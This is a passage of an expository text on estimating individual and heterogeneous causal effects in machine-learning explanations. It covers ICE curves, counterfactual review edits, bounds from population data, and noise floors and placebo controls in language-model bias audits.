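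Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, showed that the resulting curve can be almost flat even when the feature has a strong effect on every row. They generated 1,000 observations from the formula

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ × [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket equals 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and each X is uniform between −1 and 1. Raising X₂ by one unit lowers Y by 5 in about half of the observations and raises it by 5 in the rest. They then trained a model on these data. Its partial dependence curve for X₂ was nearly flat.

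To solve this, they drew a separate curve for each observation, called an individual conditional expectation curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In the example, the individual curves formed two crossing bundles, one rising and one falling. For a feature without interactions, all the curves would have the same shape and differ only in height.

They found a milder version in a model of house prices in Boston. The average curve for the age of a neighbourhood's homes was largely flat, perhaps falling slightly. But the predicted price tended to rise with age where homes had more rooms than the median and fall where they had fewer. The curves moved apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices in the data.

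A flat average curve can also distort rankings of features. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) proposes measuring a feature's importance by how much its partial dependence curve varies, using the standard deviation for continuous features. The paper acknowledges that the curves can mislead when interactions are strong. For the formula above without the noise, this measure gives X₂ an importance of 0 and X₁ about 0.12, although X₂ has 25 times as much effect on any single observation.

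In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) instead calculate the standard deviation of each individual curve before averaging. This gives about 2.89 for X₂ and leaves X₁ at 0.12. They prove for several classes of functions that their measure is never smaller than the one based on the average curve. This is the same inequality as for absolute values, with standard deviations in their place.

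Newer software reports the average effect and the variation around it as separate scores. In *Effector* (2024), Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues use a network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day has an importance of 122 rentals, which measures how much the average curve varies, and a heterogeneity of 96 rentals, which measures how far the individual curves spread around it. Much of this spread comes from an interaction between the hour and the type of day. The network predicts two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) describes the same pattern in bicycle rentals and says that when average curves are misleading, the cause is usually interactions the model has learned.

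Gkolemis and colleagues also find that one average curve per feature reproduces 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions, and that using separate curves for a few well-chosen subgroups raises this to 90.2%. The hour's effect still varies a good deal within subgroups, with a heterogeneity of 55 rentals after its curve is split by type of day, temperature and year.

Individual curves are easy to calculate for tabular data, because changing a feature only means overwriting one number in a row. This can create unrealistic rows when features are correlated, such as a freezing day in midsummer, but the model can still make a prediction for them. To change a concept such as "low price" in a review, someone has to write a new version of the review, because the concept isn't stored as a separate value.

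## Why can an individual effect not be observed directly?

An individual effect compares a unit's outcome under a treatment with the same unit's outcome under the alternative. Only one of these outcomes happens, so we can never observe the effect. Holland (1986), working within Rubin's framework of potential outcomes, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. In one of Holland's examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We see the child's test score at the end of the year, but we will never see the score the same child would have got after a year of the standard programme.

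We seem to observe an individual effect directly when we flick a light switch and compare the lamp before and after. Holland points out that this relies on two assumptions. The lamp's response must not depend on when we test it, and the first test must not change the result of the second. If the lamp had been flickering all evening for no apparent reason, we would learn little from the experiment. Neither assumption holds for the child, who is a year older by the second test and already knows the arithmetic.

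For cases like the child, Holland describes a statistical solution: give some units the treatment and others the alternative, then estimate the average effect. But he warns that if effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit we care about, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

### The missing input

A trained model is like the lamp. If its weights don't change and it uses no randomness, it always returns the same output for the same text, and running it on one review doesn't affect its output on the next. We can therefore run it on two versions of a review and observe both outputs. The difference between them is exactly the effect, on this model, of replacing one text with the other. Some models vary from run to run, which adds noise to this difference.

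The diner's case is like the child's, because the review the diner would have written after good service doesn't exist. Researchers who study models are still better off than those who study drugs, because they could compute the model's prediction if they had that review. In a drug trial, nobody can compute the patient's missing response.

Many texts could serve as the missing counterfactual. *CEBaB* uses the toy review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", and we assume the model gives it a 0.30 probability of five stars. The table shows three reviews this diner might have written after good service, with invented probabilities.

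| Possible review after good service | Chance of being written | Probability of five stars | Difference from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds "and friendly waiter" | 50% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Adds that the food also came quickly | 30% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Praises the waiter by name for several lines | 20% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The same diner on the same evening could have written any of the three reviews, so there is no single counterfactual review. The definition of the individual effect therefore uses an expected output, which here is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.69. This gives an individual effect of 0.39, whereas comparing the original with a single alternative would give 0.30, 0.40 or 0.60.

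The expectation makes the effect well defined, but we can't calculate it for a real diner because nobody knows which reviews belong in the table or how likely each one is, so someone has to construct the missing text.

### Edits by people and by language models

For *CEBaB*, crowdworkers wrote the missing texts by editing 2,299 original reviews, which expanded the dataset to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled the aspects in each text. These labels can confirm that an edited review describes bad food, but not that the original diner would have written that review if the food had been bad. *CEBaB* defines the effect it measures for two texts that originate from the same circumstances u. The crowdworkers weren't at the restaurant, so their edits meet this condition only by assumption.

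Editors also tend to change as little as possible. In the toy example, the edit replaces "but rude waiter" with "and friendly waiter" and keeps the text about the lobster and the decor. With a friendly waiter, the real diner might have stayed for dessert, felt more generous about the decor or not bothered to write a review. The edit leaves out such changes, so it probably measures something closer to the effect of the words about service than to the full effect of good service. But a small edit keeps unrelated details the same, which makes it easier to attribute the change in output to the concept.

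Language models can produce such edits much more cheaply, and researchers can include causal assumptions in the instructions. Toker and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt, and the most successful one included instructions to keep confounders fixed and let mediators change. Even with those instructions, the edit still depends on a guess about how much a mediator would change, such as how much more work experience an applicant would have had with a better education.

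Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models both approach the task by making minimal edits, and that a benchmark made of human edits therefore tests how well an explainer imitates human editing rather than how well it estimates causal effects. This seems too strong. The model's response to a human edit is a real causal effect of that edit, and it is the right quantity for someone who wants to know what would happen if the review praised the waiter. Their criticism is more convincing for someone who wants to know what would have happened if the waiter had been friendly.

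A researcher can also avoid editing by using a real review from another diner. Abraham and colleagues do this as a baseline, picking a review with the desired values for all four concepts. This kind of comparison assumes that the two units would respond identically, which Holland calls unit homogeneity. The assumption is plausible for two carefully prepared laboratory samples, but much less so for two diners whose reviews happen to share four labels.

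### Regenerating the text from a simulated process

Toker and colleagues can construct the missing text without guessing, because they control the whole data-generating process. They follow a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a simulated world of job applicants contains these two invented equations, where "man" is 1 for men and 0 for women:

education level = 1 + man + noise₁

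years of experience = 2 + 3 × education level + noise₂

For one woman, the program draws noise values of 1 and −1. Her education level is then 2 and she has 7 years of experience. GPT-4o turns these values into a personal statement, along with a persona, which supplies details such as her motivations, and a template, which supplies the structure of the story. The counterfactual statement takes three steps:

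1. **Abduction.** Fix the exogenous variables at the values behind the original text. These are the noise values 1 and −1, the persona and the template.
2. **Action.** Overwrite the applicant's gender and leave the other equations as they were.
3. **Prediction.** Run the equations again, which gives an education level of 3 and 10 years of experience, and have GPT-4o write a new statement from these values with the same persona and template.

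Abduction is usually the hard step, because the exogenous variables are hidden. *Individual Causal Inference with Structural Causal Model* (Chang, 2025) gives an example with 50 exogenous variables in which we observe only two of the resulting quantities. Infinitely many combinations of the hidden values would produce the same two observations. To find a unique solution, we would need to observe every quantity and solve each equation for its noise term. Toker and colleagues don't need to infer the hidden values, because their program records them when it creates the original text.

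The procedure also needs deterministic decoding. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every next token, which is a word or part of a word, and usually picks one at random. These random picks are exogenous variables too, but ordinary text generation doesn't record them, so researchers can't hold them fixed. Toker and colleagues therefore set GPT-4o's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable token every time. The measured effect then equals the individual effect, provided the same prompt returns the same text each time. They note that researchers could instead use generation methods that control the randomness.

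Decoding is deterministic, so without the personas and templates, GPT-4o would write only one text for each combination of concept values. Toker and colleagues found such texts generic and repetitive. The job-application dataset has 990 personas and 1,235 templates, which allow up to about 1.2 million different texts for each combination.

Simulation also avoids a difficulty with concepts like gender. Holland doesn't count a student's race or gender as a cause of a test score, because a cause must be something that could have been different for the same unit. In the simulation, the program can overwrite the value for gender, so the same unit can have a different gender.

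The resulting effects are exact only for the simulated world, where GPT-4o writes every applicant's text and the researchers' equations determine how gender influences education. Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" because the process and the texts are synthetic. They argue that the equations don't need to be realistic, since the benchmark measures how a model responds to its inputs and not how hiring works. Human reviewers found the texts coherent and judged the counterfactuals to be realistic variants. The synthetic data is good enough for testing whether an explainer can recover known effects, but it is less informative about how large the effects are in real job applications, because a model may respond differently to human writing.

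### What population outcomes leave open

Suppose we don't have pairs, only 1,000 reviews written after bad service and 1,000 written by other diners after good service, with the service assigned at random. The model gives a positive prediction for half of each set. The average effect is zero, but we can't tell from these reviews how many individual predictions would change if the service did.

Every input belongs to one of four groups:

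| Prediction after bad service | Prediction after good service | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Positive | a |
| Positive | Negative | b |
| Positive | Positive | s |
| Negative | Negative | n |

Let p0 be the share of positive predictions after bad service and p1 the share after good service. Then p0 = b + s and p1 = a + s, and the four shares add up to 1. We want to know a, the share that flips from negative to positive.

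Subtracting the two equations gives a = p1 − p0 + b. Since neither a nor b can be negative, a must be at least p1 − p0 and at least 0. It also can't exceed p1, because p1 = a + s, or 1 − p0, because 1 − p0 = a + n. Therefore

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ a ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

Every value in this range is possible, because we can always choose b, s and n to match. With p0 = p1 = 0.5, a can be anything from 0 to 0.5. As in Kallus's example of the online platform, the change might affect nobody or everybody. A larger sample would give more precise estimates of p0 and p1, but it would not narrow this range.

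*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives a medical example with two groups of patients. In both groups, 40% would survive without a treatment and 60% would survive with it. In one group, the treatment saves 20% of the patients and harms nobody. In the other, it saves 50% and kills 30%. A randomised trial would produce the same survival rates in both groups. Given those rates, the share of patients saved could be anything from 20% to 60%.

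Splitting the data into subgroups can narrow the range. Suppose half of the reviews are about cafés, where 10% of predictions are positive regardless of the service, and half are about restaurants, where 90% are positive. Overall, p0 and p1 are still 0.5. But within each subgroup, at most 10% of the predictions can flip from negative to positive, so the overall maximum falls from 50% to 10%.

An assumption about how the two outcomes are related can narrow it further. If good service never turns a positive prediction negative, b is 0 and a is exactly p1 − p0. A weaker assumption is that the outcomes are positively correlated, which Wu and Wang describe as often reasonable in practice. In their medical example, it would lower the maximum share saved from 60% to 36%. This assumption is also plausible for many reviews, since praise for the food would appear in both versions, but we can't check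 it without pairs.

Bounds also exist for continuous outputs, such as the probability of a high rating. Wu and Wang cite work by Fan and Park on the best possible ones. Let F0(y) be the share of outputs at or below y after bad service, and F1(y) the share after good service. For continuously distributed outputs, the share of inputs whose effect is at most d is

- at least the largest value of F1(y) − F0(y − d) over all y, or 0 if that is negative
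- at most 1 plus the smallest value of F1(y) − F0(y − d) over all y, or 1 if that is larger than 1.

The lower bound follows from counting inputs. If an input's output is at least y − d after bad service and at most y after good service, its effect is at most d. The first condition holds for a share 1 − F0(y − d) of the inputs and the second for a share F1(y), so both hold for a share of at least F1(y) − F0(y − d). The upper bound comes from applying the same argument to effects greater than d.

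These bounds can be very wide. Suppose the outputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1 after both kinds of service. The share of inputs whose output falls by at least 0.2 could be anything from 0, if service has no effect on any output, to 80%. The share reaches 80% if every output above 0.2 falls by 0.2 and the rest rise by 0.8, which leaves the outputs as evenly spread as before. The standard deviation of the individual effects could be anything from 0 to about 0.58. Measuring heterogeneity therefore requires either pairs or further assumptions.

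### Are claims about individual counterfactuals testable?

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks causal inference should largely do without such assumptions. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000), he argues that our conclusions may depend on assumptions about counterfactual outcomes, which we can't check empirically because we can never observe those outcomes. For example, suppose two analysts study the 2,000 unpaired reviews. One assumes that good service never makes a prediction worse and concludes that no predictions would flip. The other assumes that the two outcomes are independent and concludes that 25% would flip from negative to positive and another 25% the other way. More reviews of the same kind would never settle the disagreement. Dawid prefers to base choices on Bayesian decision theory, which compares the outcomes we expect from each action without having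 to link them person by person.

Pearl (2000) replies in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* that ordinary scientific laws also imply counterfactual claims. From Ohm's law, we can calculate what the voltage across a resistor would have been if the current had been different. We can't send two different currents through the resistor at the same moment, but we can still test the law.

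Pearl applies this to one of Dawid's examples. Someone with a headache may ask whether aspirin will help, and someone whose headache has gone may ask whether the aspirin cured it. Only the second question is counterfactual. Pearl interprets it as a prediction about that person's next headache. We could test the prediction by following people through many headaches and checking whether those who recovered after taking aspirin benefit more than average from taking it again. Pearl also notes that comparing experimental with non-experimental data can disprove some assumptions, including the assumption that a treatment never harms anyone.

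The headache test works only if people's characteristics stay the same over time, an assumption that Pearl says is testable in principle. Holland made a similar assumption about the lamp. Even if the assumption holds, the test measures how often people like this one benefit from aspirin, which may not be enough to determine what happened during one particular headache.

The dispute has continued. Pearl's *Causation and decision* (2022) compares Dawid's later decision-based framework with causal graphs. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calls recent proposals by Pearl and others on how to choose treatments for individual patients "dangerously misguided".

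When applied to concept effects, Dawid's objection is a serious problem for claims about what a real diner would have written. The diner's evening can't be repeated, so we can't check a crowdworker's edit against the review the diner would have produced. It is therefore safer to describe results from edited reviews as the effects of those edits. The objection doesn't apply to the effect of replacing one given text with another, because anyone can run the model on both. It also doesn't apply inside a fully specified simulation, where the program determines the counterfactual text.

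### Assumptions that identify individual counterfactuals

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions together allow only one value for it. *Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) states this in terms of causal models: any two permitted models that imply the same distribution of observable data must also give the same value for the quantity. The share of flipped predictions is not identifiable in this sense, because many models produce the same p0 and p1 but different values of a. Adding assumptions rules out some models, and the share becomes identifiable if the remaining models with the same p0 and p1 all give the same a. The paper also proposes a more practical standard, under which an estimator must usually get close enough to the right answer across causal models drawn from a chosen prior distribution, so whether a quantity meets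 the standard depends on that prior.

For a single numerical outcome, it is common to assume rank preservation, meaning that each review keeps its rank when the service changes. If a review's output is higher than 30% of the outputs after bad service, its output after good service would also be higher than 30% of the outputs after good service. This links every observed output to exactly one counterfactual output. If the outputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1 after both bad and good service, rank preservation implies that every individual effect is zero.

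With two or more outcomes, there is no single ranking of patients to preserve. Suppose we plot two health measurements for a large group of patients and the points form a round cloud. If we rotate the cloud about its center, it looks the same, but almost every patient has moved. If a trial shows us only the cloud under each of two treatments, we can't tell whether the treatment moved patients in this way.

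*Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (Braun, Daoud and Peña, 2026) shows how further information about the patients can help. It studies counterfactual maps, which take a patient's outcome under one treatment and return the outcome under another. It proves that every map consistent with the data is the true map combined with a symmetry, a rearrangement of the outcomes that leaves their distribution unchanged for every value of the recorded characteristics. For example, if patients who started with high counts are mostly on one side of the cloud of outcomes, a large rotation would move them to the wrong side and would be inconsistent with the data. The more the distribution differs between values of the characteristics, the fewer symmetries remain.

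In a simulation with two outcomes, the patients were divided into different numbers of groups. With one group, a patient's counterfactual outcome could be anywhere in the plane. With two groups, it could be at only two points, and with four, only at the correct point.

Braun and colleagues also used data from a randomised HIV trial, in which 532 patients took the drug zidovudine alone and 522 took it with didanosine. The outcomes were two immune-cell counts, CD4 and CD8, after 20 weeks. They divided the patients into nine groups by their counts before treatment and tested three counterfactual maps based on different assumptions. Two maps preserve ranks one outcome at a time, one starting with CD4 and the other with CD8. The third uses optimal transport, which matches distributions while moving points as little as possible overall.

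The data were consistent with all three maps, which made similar predictions for most patients. The test rejected a deliberately wrong map that included a mirror reflection (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰). It also rejected maps with an added rotation of 30° or more, but it couldn't detect rotations of up to 10°. Assumptions about individual counterfactuals can therefore have testable consequences, contrary to the broadest version of Dawid's objection. But passing the test doesn't show that a map is correct for any particular patient, or confirm the assumption that the initial counts are related to the later ones only through the patient's underlying condition.

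This method would be hard to apply to a classifier's scores because Braun and colleagues assume that two units with the same outcome under one treatment would also have the same outcome under the other. The product reviews in the previous section violate this assumption. Mentioning a low price raises the phone charger's score from 0.68 to 0.88, but the same formula would lower a luxury-goods review's score from 0.68 to about 0.38. The score alone isn't enough to predict its counterfactual, but we can at least tell from the text which kind of product the review describes.

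Researchers who don't want to rely on such assumptions can report a range for each individual effect. Wu and Wang describe conformal inference, which produces intervals that contain the effect with a chosen probability, such as 90%, averaged over the population. When one outcome is known, we only need an interval for the missing one, and we get the interval for the effect by taking the difference between the two outcomes. Conformal inference requires much weaker assumptions than rank preservation, but Wu and Wang note that the intervals are often too wide for us to learn much about the individual.

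## How much of a measured individual effect is noise?

Suppose we accept an edited review as the counterfactual. The effect we measure with it still depends partly on chance, because the editor could have worded the change differently and a language model that samples its answers may answer differently next time. For each input,

measured effect = individual effect + wording error + sampling error

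The individual effect here is the average effect over all acceptable ways of making the edit. The wording error is the difference between that average and the effect of the edit we used. The sampling error occurs because we see only a limited number of answers.

If the three parts are independent of each other, their variances add up:

Var(measured effects) = Var(individual effects) + Var(wording errors) + Var(sampling errors)

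Only the first term on the right is heterogeneity. If the three standard deviations are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, the measured variance is 0.0100 + 0.0025 + 0.0100 = 0.0225, and real differences between inputs account for 44% of it.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a similar sum and lists its assumptions, including that the random parts are independent and average zero. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance of a model's scores into parts for the item, the prompt wording and the run. The sum holds if both errors average zero for every input. An editor could easily break this condition, for example by exaggerating complaints in short reviews and softening them in long ones. The sum would then count the editor's habit as heterogeneity, and more edits by the same person would not reveal the mistake.

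### Fifty answers per version

Sampling error is the easiest part to calculate. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers to each version of a question. Suppose a model chooses a given answer with a true probability of 0.5 in both versions, so the concept has no effect. In each version, the share of the 50 samples that give this answer has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071. The difference between the two shares has a standard error of √(0.005 + 0.005) = 0.1.

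If we tested 1,000 inputs like this, we would expect to measure about 460 positive effects, 460 negative effects and 80 that are exactly zero. About 370 would be at least 0.10 in size, and nearly 60 would be at least 0.20. The concept has no effect on any of these inputs, but it would seem to raise the prediction on some and lower it on others.

The error is smaller when the model is more certain. With a true probability of 0.95 in both versions, the standard error is 0.044. Measured effects will therefore vary more across inputs on which the model is undecided, even if the true effects don't. Collecting more answers reduces the error slowly. At a probability of 0.5, we need 200 answers per version to get the standard error down to 0.05 and 1,250 to get it down to 0.02. Matton and colleagues consider large samples too expensive and instead partially pool information across questions.

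Large effects are still easy to see. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and picked the woman in 74 of 100 trials. After they swapped the candidates' genders, the same candidate, now a man, won only 30% of the time. If they ran the second version 100 times too, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so noise can't plausibly explain a drop of 44 points.

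Sampling error disappears if we can read the model's probabilities directly, as with most classifiers. The wording error remains.

### Why noise makes effects look larger

Random errors mostly cancel in a signed average but not in an average of absolute values. For the 1,000 inputs with no effect, the signed average would have a standard error of about 0.003, but the mean absolute value of the measured effects would be about 0.08. Testing more inputs would estimate the 0.08 more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to zero.

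We can't correct this by subtracting 0.08 from every result. If the true effect were 0.10 for every input and the standard error were still 0.1, the mean absolute effect would be about 0.117, and subtracting 0.08 would leave about 0.037 instead of 0.10. Variances are easier to correct because noise adds the same amount to them whatever the size of the effect. We can estimate the sampling variance from the answers themselves and subtract it.

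Flip rates, the share of inputs on which the answer changes, have a similar problem. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) works out how large it is. Suppose a model recommends an action with probability p₀ on the original and p₁ on the edited version. If we take one answer to each, they differ with probability

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

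The first term on the right is the noise floor, the rate at which two of the model's predictions for the same version differ, averaged over the two versions. The effect adds only its square to the flip rate, so a change of 0.1 in the probability adds 0.01.

Measuring the floor on the original alone is also misleading. If the probability rises from 0.9 to 1, two runs on the original disagree 18% of the time, but the flip rate is only 10%. An auditor who compared these rates would miss the effect, so a flip rate below this floor is not evidence that a model is fair.

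Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the noise floor of a clinical agent by running 16 invented cases ten times each, without changing anything. Across six kinds of decision, 8.7% of the pairs of runs disagreed, ranging from 2.2% for intensive-care escalation to 17.9% for caution about controlled substances. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so the disagreement came entirely from the other 21. An average noise floor would therefore be too high for most inputs and much too low for those where the runs disagreed.

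They recommend testing the direction of an effect with a signed test, but it can miss effects that go in opposite directions across cases. In their simulations with 300 cases and one answer per version, the test detected a difference 94% of the time when every case shifted by +0.10, but only 5% of the time when half shifted by +0.10 and half by −0.10. To find out which way each case moved, we need repeated answers to both of its versions.

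### What each control isolates

Researchers use three main controls, each of which varies something different.

| Control | What differs between the texts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing | Sampling error |
| Several edits per input | The wording of the same concept change | Wording error plus sampling error |
| Placebo edits | An irrelevant detail or phrase | Sensitivity to any edit plus sampling error |

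Repeated runs are worth doing even with deterministic decoding. Deterministic decoding removed all disagreement between runs in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a hosted model's runs still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons. Repeated runs measure noise only if the prompts are identical. In an early pilot, 5 of 24 decisions differed between supposedly identical prompts, but the researchers later found that one prompt had contained extra text and discarded that estimate of the noise floor.

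*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports a noise floor from repeated runs. Young and Matthews also try to reduce the noise by comparing two versions of a patient using the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients was significant after correction for multiple testing. A noise floor would also help interpret the flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8% from their earlier audit of emergency triage.

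Repeated runs of the same prompt don't measure how results vary with wording. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes this point about ratings by language models, where agreement between runs generalises only to the same prompt and the same model.

**Several edits per input** let us estimate the wording error. Suppose we edit each review in five ways and collect 50 answers to each edit, with the probability of a positive answer close to 0.5. Sampling alone gives each edit's share of positive answers a variance of 0.005. If the shares for the same review have a variance of 0.0075, the wording accounts for the remaining 0.0025, a standard deviation of 0.05. With only one answer per edit, we couldn't separate wording error from sampling error. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one answer per prompt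 may therefore overestimate the effect of wording.

Averaging over the five edits also makes the measured effect more accurate. The wording variance falls from 0.0025 to 0.0005, and the sampling variance of the edited versions falls from 0.005 to 0.001. But all five comparisons use the same 50 answers to the original, whose sampling variance stays at 0.005. If we increase the number of answers to the original from 50 to 250, the total noise variance falls to 0.0025. In the example at the start of this section, real heterogeneity would then account for 80% of the measured variance instead of 44%.

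**Placebo edits**, which change the text but not the concept, test whether a model is responding to the concept or would respond to almost any change. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%.

A fair placebo should change about as much text as the real edit. In a separate test on whether patients could manage their condition at home, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore match each paraphrase to the length of the edit it is compared with. They also try adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a family member coming to the appointment, and making the patient a year older.

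Their results suggest that repeated runs alone are not enough. They tested 24 combinations of edit, medical decision and model. In 14 of these, the edit changed the answers more than sampling noise would, but 12 of the 14 effects were indistinguishable from the effects of paraphrasing. The two tests use different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 effects to 2.

A concept can affect a model's answers even if changing it flips no more of them than a placebo edit, such as a paraphrase. Flip rates ignore direction, so a gender swap could shift answers consistently one way while paraphrases shift them both ways. Yang and colleagues found something like this when a model classified people as professors or nurses from their biographies. Making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for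 a paraphrase. A paraphrase can also change the meaning by accident, in which case the placebo overstates the noise.

If a placebo changes the output for a single input as much as the gender swap does, we have little reason to attribute the change to gender.

### Names, hobbies and list position

The design of an audit can affect its results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) compares these design effects with demographic effects, using 40,726 requests to five models. The researchers took 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage and gave them names that suggest different races and genders. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in four kinds of lists, each containing four profiles.

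| What the comparison varies | Rest of the profiles | Lists with tied ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Names suggesting four races | Identical | 100% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood | Identical | 100% |
| Names suggesting four races | Different quality | 0% |
| Names suggesting one race and gender (placebo) | Different quality | 0% |

The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties in the first row are not specific to race and don't show that the models recognised a test of racial bias and hid their preferences. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is a sensible answer for nearly identical profiles.

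None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction, but being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between these two effects was not significant, so the study shows that position matters about as much as the demographic effects but doesn't show that it matters more.

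Vohra and Ravikiran balanced the lists so that each race appeared equally often in each position. This removes the position effect from the average for each race, but not from a candidate's rank in a single list. Anyone measuring an individual effect should therefore keep the candidate in the same position, or try every position and average the results.

The study added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to test what size of effect it could detect. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48, but its estimate for a disparity of 0.10 was 0.08, with an interval that included zero. The study could therefore have missed small average effects, as well as larger individual effects that cancelled out in the average.

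One of their own controls also went wrong. They found that its schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. Rewording the instructions had seemed to lower the ratings of applicants with Black names by 0.32 points relative to those with White names, but the gap was 0.01 when they compared the same applications.

### A noise floor for simulated survey respondents

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) measures a noise floor for language models that answer surveys in place of people. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and asked them to answer 68 questions about work as those employees would. They then changed one field in each profile, for example from manager to non-manager, and asked again.

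They report the average change in two ways. One divides it by the standard deviation of scores among the 263 people in the original survey. The other, which I call the standardised shift, divides it by the standard deviation of the changes across the 100 simulated employees. Both figures in the table ignore the sign and are averages over 12 scales and all the models.

| Field changed | Shift in human standard deviations | Standardised shift | Difference between human groups |
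|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.49 | 1.07 | 0.46 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 | 0.17 | None detected |

To estimate the noise floor, they ran 30 unchanged profiles 20 times on each of 31 models. They found that with 100 respondents, run-to-run noise alone would produce a standardised shift of about 0.09. This is close to the theoretical value of about 0.08. The average of 100 independent changes has a standard error of a tenth of their standard deviation, and its expected size, ignoring the sign, is slightly smaller than that.

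The effects of role and education are far above the floor. The gender effect is about twice the floor on average, but below it for 7 of the 37 models. A small but consistent effect can also produce a large standardised shift. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest standardised shift for gender, 0.40, though its answers moved by only 0.10 human standard deviations.

This floor comes from repeated runs, so it doesn't include the effect of wording. When the researchers translated the questionnaire from Lithuanian into English, the average answer to a question moved by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 points between repeated runs.

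The floor of 0.09 also applies only to an average over 100 respondents. If the changes were pure noise, the typical change for one respondent would be about 0.8, almost ten times the floor. To measure one simulated employee's response as precisely as the average, we would need about 100 runs of each version of that employee's profile.

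## How are effects estimated for a subgroup, or from few samples per input?

If the concepts in a dataset have labels, we can estimate conditional effects from the model's outputs on existing inputs, without editing them. The simplest way is a regression method called the S-learner. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) describes it for treatments. We fit a single regression model that predicts the outcome from the treatment and every other recorded characteristic. We then predict the outcome for the same characteristics with and without the treatment, and take the difference.

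Abraham and colleagues adapted this to concepts. They train a logistic regression to predict the classifier's output from a review's labels for food, service, ambiance and noise. To estimate the effect of better service, they change the service label from negative to positive, keep the other three labels, and take the difference between the two predictions. Separate models predict the labels of new reviews.

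The regression compares reviews by different diners, so it relies on two conditions that Künzel and colleagues state for treatments. First, there must be no confounders besides the labelled concepts. Second, every combination of the other labels must include reviews with good service and reviews with bad service, or the regression has to extrapolate.

### A regression without interactions

The product reviews from earlier show what the S-learner can miss. Mentioning a low price raised the model's output for everyday goods and lowered it for luxury goods. With P again standing for a mention of a low price and L for luxury goods, an S-learner without an interaction term fits

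log-odds = a + b × P + d × L

The estimated effect on the log-odds is b for every review, so it can't change sign between subgroups.

Suppose a dataset contains three reviews of everyday goods for every review of luxury goods. The reviews in each category are split equally between its two products, and half the reviews of each product mention a low price.

| Goods | Average output, price not mentioned | Average output, low price mentioned | Conditional effect | S-learner's estimate |
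|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.515 | 0.765 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| Luxury | 0.765 | 0.515 | −0.25 | +0.125 |

The estimate of +0.125 equals the average effect over the whole dataset (0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25). But it is half the true effect for everyday goods and has the wrong sign for luxury goods. If the dataset contained equal numbers of each kind, the estimate would be 0 for both.

Adding a term e × P × L fixes this. The effect on the log-odds is then b for everyday goods and b + e for luxury goods, so the two can have opposite signs. *CEBaB* has four concepts with three values each, so for each log-odds it models, the regression needs 8 coefficients for the labels and another 24 for all the pairwise interactions. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025) also mentions nonlinear models as an alternative to adding interaction terms by hand.

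Even a perfect regression would recover only the conditional effect. Künzel and colleagues split the mean squared error of an estimate, measured against the individual effects, into two parts:

error = variation of individual effects around the conditional effect + error in estimating the conditional effect

A better regression can reduce only the last part. In the example, variation within subgroups contributes 0.0025, while leaving out the interaction adds about 0.047.

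### Separate models and causal forests

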